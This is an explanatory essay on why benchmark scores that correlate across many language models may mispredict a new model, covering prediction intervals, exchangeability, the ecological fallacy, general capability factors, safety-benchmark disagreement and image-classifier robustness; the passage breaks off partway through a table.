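# Why two measures that agree across many AI models can disagree for a new one

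## What a correlation across models says about one model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People who evaluate these models often want to know things that are slow or expensive to measure, such as how well a model will handle months of real engineering work. They therefore use a proxy, a score that stands in for what they want to know and is quicker or cheaper to get. The proxy is usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an agreed scoring method.

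Running a model on a full benchmark costs money, so some evaluators use a micro-benchmark, a small subset of the questions chosen to rank models as the full set would. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) tested whether such subsets also predict how two models compare on questions that played no part in the selection. The predictions were almost as good as on the original questions when the selection drew on a whole benchmark, and slightly worse when it drew on one subtask at a time. This is reassuring about new questions, but the reassurance doesn't extend to new models.

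The usual evidence for a proxy is a cross-model correlation. An evaluator gives tests A and B to many models, plots each model as one point, and computes the correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (every point on one rising line). The models tested are the model population, and the straight line that best fits the points is the trend line, which predicts B from A. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports one such correlation across 38 models. The stronger a model was, the larger the share of its wrong answers that tended to match the mistakes a theory of human reasoning predicts (*r* = 0.364). A and B can also come from the same questions. For example, A can be the share a model gets right at the first attempt, and B its pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

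If measures A and B have agreed across past models, a new model's high score on A is evidence that it will also do well on B, but doesn't guarantee it.

Much of the worry about that step comes from how developers train models. They first produce a base model through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, such as questions with good answers. Many recent models then go through reasoning RL, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes out attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely. Only some problems have answers that a program can check, so most of the problems used come from mathematics and code. Pretraining on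 text about nearly everything could plausibly raise A and B together. Rewards for correct mathematics may or may not do the same, and if nobody trained the old models that way, their scores provide no direct evidence either way.

Two measures, A and B, can be correlated across models and still disagree for a new one, for three reasons. First, points scatter around the trend line, so even an ordinary model can miss it. This is imprecision rather than a fallacy, and it remains even when the other two problems are absent. Second, the new model may not come from the population that produced the line. That would violate exchangeability, the assumption that the new case could as well have been one of the old ones. Third, the relation between models may differ from the effect of changing one model. Models that do better on A also do better on B, but raising a given model's score on A may not change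 its score on B. Only confusing these two relations is the ecological fallacy proper, the error of inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages.

### Scatter around the trend line

Take an invented population of models with two scores, X for the proxy and Y for the thing of interest. Each score is the sum of a shared ability T and something peculiar to the test:

X = T + u
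Y = T + v

Here u might be a model's familiarity with the format of the questions on the X test, and v the same for Y. The three quantities vary independently from model to model, T with a standard deviation of 3 points, u and v with a standard deviation of 1. (T plays the part of a general capability factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most differences between models' benchmark scores.)

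Each score then has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. The covariance of X and Y is 9, because they have only T in common, so their correlation is 9/10 = 0.9. Neither score causes the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), sleeping in one's clothes is associated with a headache the next morning because drinking the night before leads to both. The association vanishes among people who drank the same amount. Likewise, X and Y would have no correlation among models with exactly the same T.

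The slope of the trend line is the covariance divided by the variance of X, again 0.9, so a model one point higher on X should be 0.9 points higher on Y. A model's residual is the difference between its actual Y score and the score the line predicts. The residuals have a variance of 10 × (1 − 0.9²) = 1.9 and a standard deviation of about 1.38. This gives a 95% prediction interval of about plus or minus 2.7 points, the range in which a new model's Y score should fall 95 times in 100 if the model comes from the same population. Without the X score, an evaluator would have to allow plus or minus 6.2 points. A correlation of 0.9, which most fields would consider high, therefore cuts the uncertainty about one model by a little more than half.

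Kennaway (1998), in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction*, makes the same point more starkly. Suppose two variables follow the usual bell-shaped joint distribution, and we use one to predict only whether an individual is above or below average on the other. The chance of being right is arccos(−*r*)/π. This is two-thirds at a correlation of 0.5, compared with half by guessing at random, and four-fifths at 0.8. Reaching 95% requires a correlation of 0.988. The same formula gives the chance that, of two individuals picked at random, the one that scores higher on one variable also scores higher on the other, which is close to the question an evaluator faces when choosing between two models. That chance is about 86% for the invented population, where the correlation was 0.9. It is about 62% for the 38 models and their human-like mistakes, where *r* was only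 0.364 but clearly statistically significant.

Kennaway's conclusion that correlations below 0.99 are useless for reliable predictions about individuals seems too strong for this purpose, because evaluators can often accept a range. They can also use a proxy for screening, trusting it for models far from the average and running the expensive test on the rest. But on Kennaway's figures, a correlation of 0.9 is enough to classify less than half the population as above or below average with 95% confidence, and screening saves at most about 43% of the cost of testing everybody.

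A proxy is less useful for comparing candidates that are similar. If the two tests stay the same but we look only at models of similar ability, among which T has a standard deviation of 1, each score has a variance of 2, the covariance is 1, and the correlation drops to 0.5. The proxy is as good as before, but this group lacks the differences it was good at detecting. Within the group, the prediction interval is plus or minus 2.4 points, against 2.8 for someone who ignores X, and the chance of putting two models in the right order falls from 86% to 67%. A correlation computed over everything from small old models to the newest large ones can therefore be very high, even though the reader may be choosing between two systems near the top.

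The correlation is also an estimate. By Kennaway's method, an observed correlation of 0.9 among 20 models shows only that the true correlation is at least 0.80, at 95% confidence. That calculation treats the 20 models as independent draws, which is a generous assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 350 models and found considerable overlap in their mistakes. On one leaderboard's data, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models share failings to that extent, 20 of them may provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent models.

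### A model from a different population

Everything so far depends on the condition "if the model comes from the same population". Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, made that condition the centre of their account of statistics. They argued that inference uses data on a set of units to reach a statement about a further unit, and that standard procedures concentrate on the data and neglect how the further unit is connected to them. They made that connection with exchangeability, an idea from the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. A set of units is exchangeable in some quantity if the joint probability distribution of their values stays the same however the units are permuted, so shuffling the names attached to the scores would not change what anyone expected. A further unit is exchangeable with the set if the set remains exchangeable when that unit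 is added.

In one of their medical examples, doctors have given a test for a disease to 100 patients, and 40% of those who tested positive had the disease. If a new patient is exchangeable with the 100 in both test result and disease, a positive result means a 40% probability of disease. But one might instead judge the new patient exchangeable only in test result *given* disease. The test then responds to sick and healthy people as it did before, but the new patient may come from a place where the disease is rarer, so the 40% no longer carries over.

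A trend line fitted to earlier models applies to a new one if the new model is exchangeable with them in Y given X. This means that among models with the same proxy score X, the new model's Y could just as well have belonged to any of the others. The new model can be larger or have a higher X than most, as long as the relation between X and Y is the same and the line is not extended far beyond the data.

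Suppose a new training method adds 4 points to X and nothing to Y, perhaps by teaching the model a style of answering that the X test rewards. In the terms of the example, u rises by 4 while T and v stay the same. The trend line predicts a Y that is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points higher, just as it would if greater ability had produced the extra 4 points. Since Y has not changed, the line overpredicts it by 3.6 points on average, about 2.6 standard deviations of the residuals.

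An evaluator who measures only X cannot distinguish a model with a raised u from one with a high T. Measuring Y as well will usually expose the shift, but ordinary scatter sometimes offsets the shortfall in Y. If the new model is otherwise a random draw from the old population, its Y will fall outside the prediction interval about three times in four. If the method had added only 2 points to X, the overprediction would be 1.8 points, and Y would fall outside the interval about one time in four. A residual inside the interval is therefore weak evidence that a new kind of model fits the old relation. Several models of the new kind, all somewhat below the line, would be much better evidence that it does not.

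Studying more old models would let the evaluator estimate the slope and the residuals more precisely, but it would not show in advance whether a model with a different training history belongs with them. A correlation of 0.99 from a thousand models is no more help with that question than a correlation of 0.9 from twenty. Lindley and Novick treat probability as the number a particular person attaches to an event given what that person knows. On that view, exchangeability is a judgement about how the new case relates to the old ones.

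Lindley and Novick quote the statistician R. A. Fisher, who similarly held that a population's frequency applies to an individual only if nobody can identify a sub-group that contains the individual and has a different frequency. A model trained with reasoning RL clearly belongs to a recognisable sub-group if the rest of the population had no such training. The relation between the two measures may still be the same for that model, since models also differ in name and release date, and nobody expects those differences to change a trend line. But once we know about the difference in training, we can't justify assuming symmetry without checking. Lindley and Novick add that exchangeability always concerns a particular quantity, so the same units may be exchangeable for one quantity and not for another. A model could be an ordinary member of the population for predicting its physics score from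 its mathematics score, but an outsider for predicting how often it invents facts.

An error bar on a benchmark score measures how precisely the evaluator knows X. Even a very narrow and correct one doesn't show whether X still goes with Y for this model. Such error bars usually treat the questions, rather than the models, as exchangeable. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026), for instance, holds one model fixed and examines how far its score reflects the particular questions in the benchmark. Data can contradict the assumption in this setting, because it implies that fresh questions from the same subject should not be negatively related. Comparing a model's scores on two halves of a test offers a rough check.

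### Differences between models and changes in one model

Developers ask more often than evaluators how much Y will rise if they raise X by 4 points. The same arithmetic shows that the answer depends on how they raise X. If training raises T by 4, Y also rises by 4, but if it raises u by 4, Y does not change. Neither result matches the 3.6 points that the trend line predicts. The line's slope of 0.9 is the average of these two effects, weighted by the shares of past variation in X that came from T (nine-tenths) and u (one-tenth). The slope therefore describes how past models came to differ, and it can't be used to predict whether the next gain in X will come from T or u.

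In 1939, long before language models, the psychologist E. L. Thorndike illustrated this problem with invented data for people in twelve districts of a city. He gave each person an intelligence quotient and a number of rooms per person in the household. Kurz recomputed the correlations in *The ecological fallacy* and found exactly 0 within every district, 0.45 for all the people pooled together, and 0.91 for the twelve district averages. Someone who saw only the averages would think that intelligence and living space were closely related, even though they are unrelated among people in the same district.

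The sociologist Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), found the same trouble in real data, the United States census of 1930. Among some 97 million people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. Across persons, that makes a correlation of 0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. Across the states, the correlation between the percentage foreign-born and the percentage illiterate was −0.526, and across the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions it was −0.619. So the state figures alone would suggest that immigrants were the more literate group. The negative sign came from where immigrants lived: they tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate than elsewhere. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and that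 the state correlation should be −0.46. The argument survives.)

A correlation across group averages is what Robinson called an ecological correlation. To see why it can part company with the correlation across persons, take groups of N people each and write X̄ and Ȳ for a group's averages. Then

Cov(X̄, Ȳ) = (1/N) × C_same + ((N − 1)/N) × C_other

C_same is the covariance between X and Y in the same person, which is the quantity of interest in a study of individuals. C_other is the covariance between one person's X and *another* group member's Y. With one person per group, the covariance of the group averages is just C_same. When a group has millions of people, as a state does, C_same contributes almost nothing, and the covariance of the averages depends almost entirely on how one resident's foreign birth is related to other residents' illiteracy. That relation can be negative even when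 the relation within persons is positive.

Robinson gave the link in terms of correlations. Let r be the correlation across all individuals, r_w the average correlation inside the groups, and r_e the ecological correlation. Let η_X² be the share of the variance of X that lies between groups, and η_Y² the same for Y. Then

r_e = [r − r_w × √(1 − η_X²) × √(1 − η_Y²)] / (η_X × η_Y)

In Thorndike's data the within-group correlation, r_w, is 0, so the ecological correlation is the pooled correlation divided by η_X × η_Y. That product is about one half, so a pooled correlation of 0.45 gives an ecological correlation of 0.91. Robinson showed from the equation that the ecological and individual correlations can be equal only if the within-group correlation is at least as strong as the correlation in the whole population, and thought all the available evidence was against that. He concluded that ecological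 correlations cannot substitute for individual ones.

Ecological correlations also tend to be larger than individual ones, as Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer observe in a passage reproduced in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011). Averaging cancels out individual peculiarities. If we sort the invented models into families of ten with the same T and average each family's scores, the correlation rises from 0.9 to 0.99, though no model has changed. Robinson's correlations between race and illiteracy also rise, from 0.203 across persons to 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions.

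The sociologist Hanan Selvin introduced the term "ecological fallacy" in 1958, when he wrote about Émile Durkheim's study of suicide. Durkheim had found more suicides in the Prussian provinces that had more Protestants. This pattern appears to come from non-Protestants, whose suicide rate was highest in the most Protestant provinces, according to Lancaster University's *Methods for Spatially Aggregated Data*. It therefore may not show that Protestants were more likely to kill themselves.

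Simpson's paradox is closely related to the ecological fallacy. The ecological fallacy infers something about individuals from group averages, whereas in Simpson's paradox an association among individuals appears, disappears or reverses when one splits the same individuals into subgroups. In Simpson's own numbers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, treated and untreated patients have the same overall recovery rate of 50%, but treatment is associated with a higher recovery rate among men (61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%).

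Robinson's problem concerns groups such as states or districts, so applying it to a single language model takes an extra step. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, provides that step with an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Across people, fast typists make fewer errors, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But anyone who tries to type faster than usual will make more errors. Kurz simulated 50 people on 50 occasions each. On a single occasion, the correlation between speed and errors across people was −0.70, while the correlations within each person clustered around 0.3. Here the person corresponds to Robinson's group, and the occasions correspond to its members. MATILDA's *Ecological fallacy*, a teaching page from Utrecht University, also counts it as an ecological fallacy to infer what happens within an individual from results for a population.

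Here, a model corresponds to the typist, and versions of that model saved before and after a stage of training correspond to the occasions. The cross-model correlation compares different models, while measuring the effect of a training stage requires comparing versions of one model. Kennaway pointed out that the results of these two kinds of comparison need not be related, because a rising cloud of points can be made up of smaller clouds, one for each individual, that slope in any direction.

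In the Lancaster University notes, β is the slope inside a group, and γ is the additional effect of belonging to a group with a higher average X. A regression on the group averages estimates β + γ, and group averages alone are not enough to separate the two. For AI models, β is how much Y changes when some kind of training raises X by one point, and γ is the effect of everything else that has distinguished high-scoring models from low-scoring ones, such as size or the quality of the pretraining text. If a training method changes only u, then β is 0 and the whole slope of 0.9 is γ.

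An epidemiological paper, *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, defines the fallacy in causal terms, as a difference between the relation among aggregates and the true, causal relation at the level of individuals. This definition fits the developer's case best, because "what will this training do to Y?" is a question about cause and effect. An evaluator who uses a trend line across models to predict the Y of one more model does not commit the fallacy, because the evaluator is working at a single level, from models to a model. Robinson's "They cannot" does not apply there. If the new model resulted from the same mixture of causes as the old ones, the line will predict its Y as well as the scatter allows, even if β is 0 for every training method a developer might try next.

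A trend line can also fail for a new model without anyone confusing a correlation across models with an effect within one model. For example, a model built from scratch on different pretraining text may sit far from the line, even though it has no earlier version to compare it with. Researchers need Y scores from several models of a new kind to check whether that kind belongs to the old population. If they want to know what a stage of training does, they need X and Y from the same model before and after that stage. They should preferably measure more than one model, since a method that raises only u in one base model may raise some T in another.

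## Why benchmark scores agree across language models

Real models behave much as if they had a shared ability like the T we gave the invented models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so it is 1 when two benchmarks put them in the same order.) The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark. The individual correlations are rough because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair.

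Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a larger and more uniform set of scores from a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model under the same conditions. In July 2026 the leaderboard held 421 usable configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The twelve benchmarks ranged from graduate-level science questions to simulated banking work. Zhu's main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites two earlier studies that found the same pattern in older models, with mean correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

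### One number behind many scores

Researchers usually summarise this agreement with principal component analysis. They start from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescale each column to a variance of 1. They then choose a weight for each benchmark so that the weighted sum of a model's scores varies as much as possible across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the variance could be increased just by using larger weights. This weighted sum is the first principal component. The second has the largest variance of any weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks.

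If *p* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first principal component has a variance of 1 + (*p* − 1)*r*, out of a total of *p*. With twelve benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, that is 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69, or 81% of the total. The correlations in Zhu's data are not all equal, but the actual figure was close, at 9.53, or 79.4%. A large first component therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation, and adds little evidence that models have a single underlying ability.

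Random numbers also produce a first component, so Zhu measured the components of random tables of the same size. In 95% of these tables, the first component was below 1.79 and the second was below 1.57. The second component of the real scores was 0.91, so only the first component clearly exceeds chance.

A component mixes what the benchmarks share with what is peculiar to each. In the invented population, the first component of X and Y has 95% of the variance, although T accounts for only 90% of each score. Factor analysis tries to separate the two. In its simplest form it writes the rescaled score on benchmark *j* as

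score_j = λ_j × f + e_j

Here f is a factor that all the benchmarks share, λ_j (the loading) is how strongly benchmark *j* depends on it, and e_j is what is left over. The correlation between two benchmarks should then equal the product of their loadings, and a program searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations. For X and Y, two loadings of 0.95 would give the correlation of 0.9. If one factor can't reproduce the correlations well, the researcher can add more.

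In this equation, f is the general capability factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, also from Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Zhu's figure of 74.5% measures a different quantity, the first factor's share of the variance that Zhu's three extracted factors jointly explain. The statistical rule Zhu had chosen in advance called for only one factor, but with one factor that share is 100% by definition.

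The size of the general factor depends on which models and tests are included. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI found that it explained about half in a broader collection of benchmarks. The equivalent figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40–60%, according to Krakauer.

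Even a dominant factor predicts a single model's scores imprecisely. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the average of a model's other eleven scores. The average accounted for 77% of the variance, and the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. That implies a 95% range of roughly plus or minus 0.9 standard deviations, compared with plus or minus 2 without the other scores. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the typical error to 0.43 with linear prediction methods, but increased it with methods based on decision trees. Some predictions missed by much more. On GDPval, a benchmark of paid professional tasks, the version of Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above the three-factor prediction.

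### Release date and shared lineage

High-scoring models tend to be recent. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variance of the first factor (R² = 0.505). To see how much agreement would remain without the date, Zhu fitted a line of score against release date for each benchmark, then repeated the factor analysis on how far each model scored above or below that line. This compares each model with what was usual when it was released. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7, so the true drop could be zero. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

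Krakauer made the same adjustment to the 19 models and five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. A trend over time can create a correlation by itself. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two scores with only this trend in common would have a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58. But models that scored above the norm for their release date on one of these benchmarks also tended to do so on the other. The correlation between these date-adjusted scores was 0.47, the lowest of the ten pairs of benchmarks, and the average across pairs was 0.71. In this small sample, release date produces much of the agreement, but among models released around the same time, those that do better on one benchmark still tend to do better on others.

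Release date is a proxy for everything that developers changed over time, including computing power, data and training methods. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.96 between models' scores on the first component and the logarithm of the computing power used to train them. Removing the effect of release date therefore also removes real progress, as Zhu points out.

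A wide range of release dates also strengthens correlations, as a wide range of ability did in the invented population. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete and has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

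Models also resemble each other because developers share designs, data and sometimes whole models. The 60% agreement on wrong answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* came from a leaderboard of 71 models, where random picks among the wrong options would have agreed 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. There, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and two with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

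A correlation can be much less certain when the models behind it are related. If 20 models show a correlation of 0.9 but belong to only eight families of near copies, there are effectively eight data points, and the lower bound on the true correlation falls from about 0.8 to about 0.63. This is an extreme case, since related models usually differ somewhat, and two models that give the same wrong answers don't necessarily have the same strengths across benchmarks. Duplicates also don't seem to have created the general factor in Zhu's data, because the first factor's share rose to 90.2% when each model was limited to one configuration. However, that check doesn't remove the ancestry that different models share.

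### One deep ability or many raised together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

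Suppose that in the invented population, where X = T + u and Y = T + v, X is a mathematics score and Y is a factual recall score. T is an ability in the deep world, but in the contingent world it could be a developer's budget. Every developer so far has divided its budget equally between mathematics and facts, so a bigger budget raises both scores. Because the equations are identical, the correlation, trend line and factor loadings are the same in both worlds, and no amount of further data on models of this kind could distinguish them.

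Suppose a developer changes the mix by spending all of its extra budget on mathematics. In the deep world, this raises T, and recall improves about as much as the trend line predicts. In the contingent world, it raises only u, so recall doesn't move and the line overpredicts it. Even in the contingent world, though, the line still predicts recall for new models as long as developers keep dividing their budgets in the old way.

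Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Krakauer traces it to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that scores on different mental tests correlate and proposed a single general intelligence behind them. Godfrey Thomson answered in 1916 that tests could correlate merely because they draw on overlapping sets of processes. For instance, if two tests each depend equally on 100 small, unrelated abilities and share 79 of them, their scores will have a correlation of 0.79, which matches the average in Zhu's data, even without a general ability. Thomson's explanation also allows for cases between Epoch AI's two extremes. Training that improves some of the 79 shared abilities would raise both scores, while training that improves some of the 21 abilities specific to one test would raise only that test's score.

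Epoch AI's own evidence comes from the second principal component of its benchmark data. This component has positive weights on agentic benchmarks, in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks over many steps. It has negative weights on two vision benchmarks and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. An evaluator who knew only a Claude model's general capability would tend to underestimate its performance on agentic tasks and overestimate its performance on advanced mathematics.

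Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. If one ability governed everything, concentrating on one kind of task shouldn't produce this pattern. But the component was only borderline statistically significant, and it was named only after someone had looked at the list of models. Epoch AI also filled in each model's missing scores from the five most similar models. For a Claude model, these may often be other Claude models, so the method could exaggerate how much Claude models resemble each other.

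Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that models have not trained on. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would support the idea that a deep ability lies behind the scores. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't easily tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could bias the sample of benchmarks.

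Another approach is to train models that differ only in their mix of data. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, did this with nine mixtures, varying the source of the web text and its proportion relative to code and curated material such as Wikipedia. They trained a model on each mixture at two sizes, 240 million and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and tested them on 20 benchmarks in four categories. Comparing models of the same size removed the usual differences in computing power, and much of the usual agreement disappeared. Across the nine mixtures, benchmarks of common sense tended to correlate negatively with one another, as did benchmarks of word and sentence meaning, so a mixture that improved one benchmark often worsened others in the same category. Only the science benchmarks agreed clearly, with a mean correlation of 0.24 at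 the smaller size and 0.50 at the larger.

A single underlying ability can't explain negative correlations. If the mixtures barely affected that ability, the correlations should be near zero, and if some mixtures were better for it, they should be positive. The results look more like the effect of a fixed budget of training text, where more of one kind means less of another. The pattern may also depend on model size, since agreement in most categories rose, or became less negative, in the larger models. But both sizes are tiny by current standards, and nine mixtures are few for estimating any one correlation. Related benchmarks can also disagree simply because some models are more familiar with the kind of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agreed more closely once every model had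 trained on the task before the test.

Krakauer checked whether the general factor had weakened among large commercial models as training methods changed. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 arrived. This drop would be expected if the new training raised some scores and not others. But four models are far too few to establish that, as Krakauer says, and these four all scored near the top, which by itself would lower the correlations. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share of the variance among all the models added so far never fell below 90%.

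### Predicting science scores from coding scores

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, fitted a trend line to two benchmarks that look quite different. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix reported problems in real software projects, whereas GPQA Diamond consists of science questions. Amin collected scores, most of them reported by the developers themselves, for 34 models that ten developers released between June 2024 and March 2026. The correlation was 0.72, and the trend line was

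GPQA = 0.513 × SWE + 46.4

with a 95% prediction interval of plus or minus 16.2 points. For a model with a SWE-bench score of 80, the line predicts 0.513 × 80 + 46.4 = 87.4 on GPQA, with a range from 71 to above 100. The top of that range is impossible, because a straight line with the same scatter everywhere takes no account of the maximum score. The bottom is lower than the 73.3 that Amin lists for o1-preview, a model from 2024. Someone who ignored the coding score would have to allow about plus or minus 23 points, so a correlation of 0.72 removes only about 30% of the uncertainty.

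Five models came out after Amin had fixed the line. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 both scored 2.9 points above it, DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.3 above, Qwen3.6-27B 1.8 above, and GLM-5.1 0.3 below. All five were well inside the prediction interval, and on average they were 2.0 points from the line.

The line predicted the new models' scores well, but this was a weak test. Much of the interval's width comes from older and weaker models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 26.2 points below the line. Of the 34 original models, 17 had SWE-bench scores of 74 or more, and all of these except Claude Sonnet 4.6 (13.1 below) were within 7 points of the line. An evaluator could have done nearly as well without any coding scores by guessing that each new model would match the average GPQA score of those 17, about 87, which would have missed by 3.0 points on average. Among those 17, the correlation between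 the two benchmarks in Amin's figures is only about 0.2, or about 0.5 without Claude Sonnet 4.6. The new models also came from developers already in the sample, and GLM-5.1 had exactly the same two scores as its predecessor, GLM-5.

To get closer to predicting an unfamiliar kind of model, Amin also left out all of one developer's models, refitted the line to the other developers' models, and used it to predict the scores of those left out. Across the four developers with enough models, the average error was 9.2 points, ranging from 6.5 for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic.

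OpenAI's early reasoning models all scored above the line: o1-preview by 5.7 points, o1 by 10.6, o3-mini by 8.0 and o3 by 5.8. The earlier GPT-4o was 9.8 points below it. None of these residuals would be alarming alone, but four on the same side suggest that something about the new models raised their science scores relative to their software-repair scores. A single model can also move relative to the line without retraining. Amin lists GPT-5.4 at two reasoning-effort settings with the same coding score but GPQA scores of 84.2 and 92.0. If the coding score really was unchanged, the higher setting moved the model 7.8 points relative to the line.

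### Safety scores

Safety scores agree much less than capability scores. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Capability benchmarks agreed strongly, whether or not they were meant to measure the same concept. But among benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, for detecting unsafe content, or for social bias, correlations were often near zero or negative. A good score on one bias benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a good score on another. Desai and colleagues caution that this needn't mean the benchmarks are badly made, since a word such as "bias" may cover several different things. In their analysis, two benchmarks with the same scoring format also tended to agree more than two meant to measure the same concept.

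The correlation between safety and capability can even change sign depending on how the models were trained. Ren and colleagues compared 24 base models with 22 chat models, which were trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, more capable base models tended to do slightly worse (a correlation of −0.25), while more capable chat models tended to do better (0.55). On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, the correlation went from −0.32 to 0.18. With so few models, the change on CrowS-Pairs could be chance, but the change on the cyberattack test is less likely to be. An evaluator who had studied only base models would have expected a more capable chat model to refuse less often, and would usually have been wrong.

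## Image classifiers: accuracy on familiar and on unfamiliar pictures

Before turning to language models, researchers studied this kind of agreement closely in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The standard test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Developers trained a classifier on about 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs, then measured its accuracy (the share of pictures it labelled correctly) on others from the same collection. But users also wanted it to work on pictures from other sources, so accuracy on familiar pictures became a proxy for accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

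### Hundreds of classifiers on one line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by closely repeating the original procedure. The 78 standard classifiers, whose developers had made no special effort to make them robust, all did worse on the new pictures. But a line fitted to their accuracies on the two test sets had an R² of 1.00 after rounding, so it accounted for nearly all the variance in ImageNetV2 accuracy. The fit was also close for ObjectNet (0.95), which shows everyday objects from random viewpoints and against random backgrounds. For two sets of video frames, R² was 0.95 and 0.83.

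Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this to more than 3,000 models and to other tasks, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. They included methods much older than modern neural networks, such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar ones in the training set. On several tasks the old methods fell on the same line as the new ones. More training data, longer training and different settings moved a classifier along the line but not off it. Some of their results were:

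| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten categories) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
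| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

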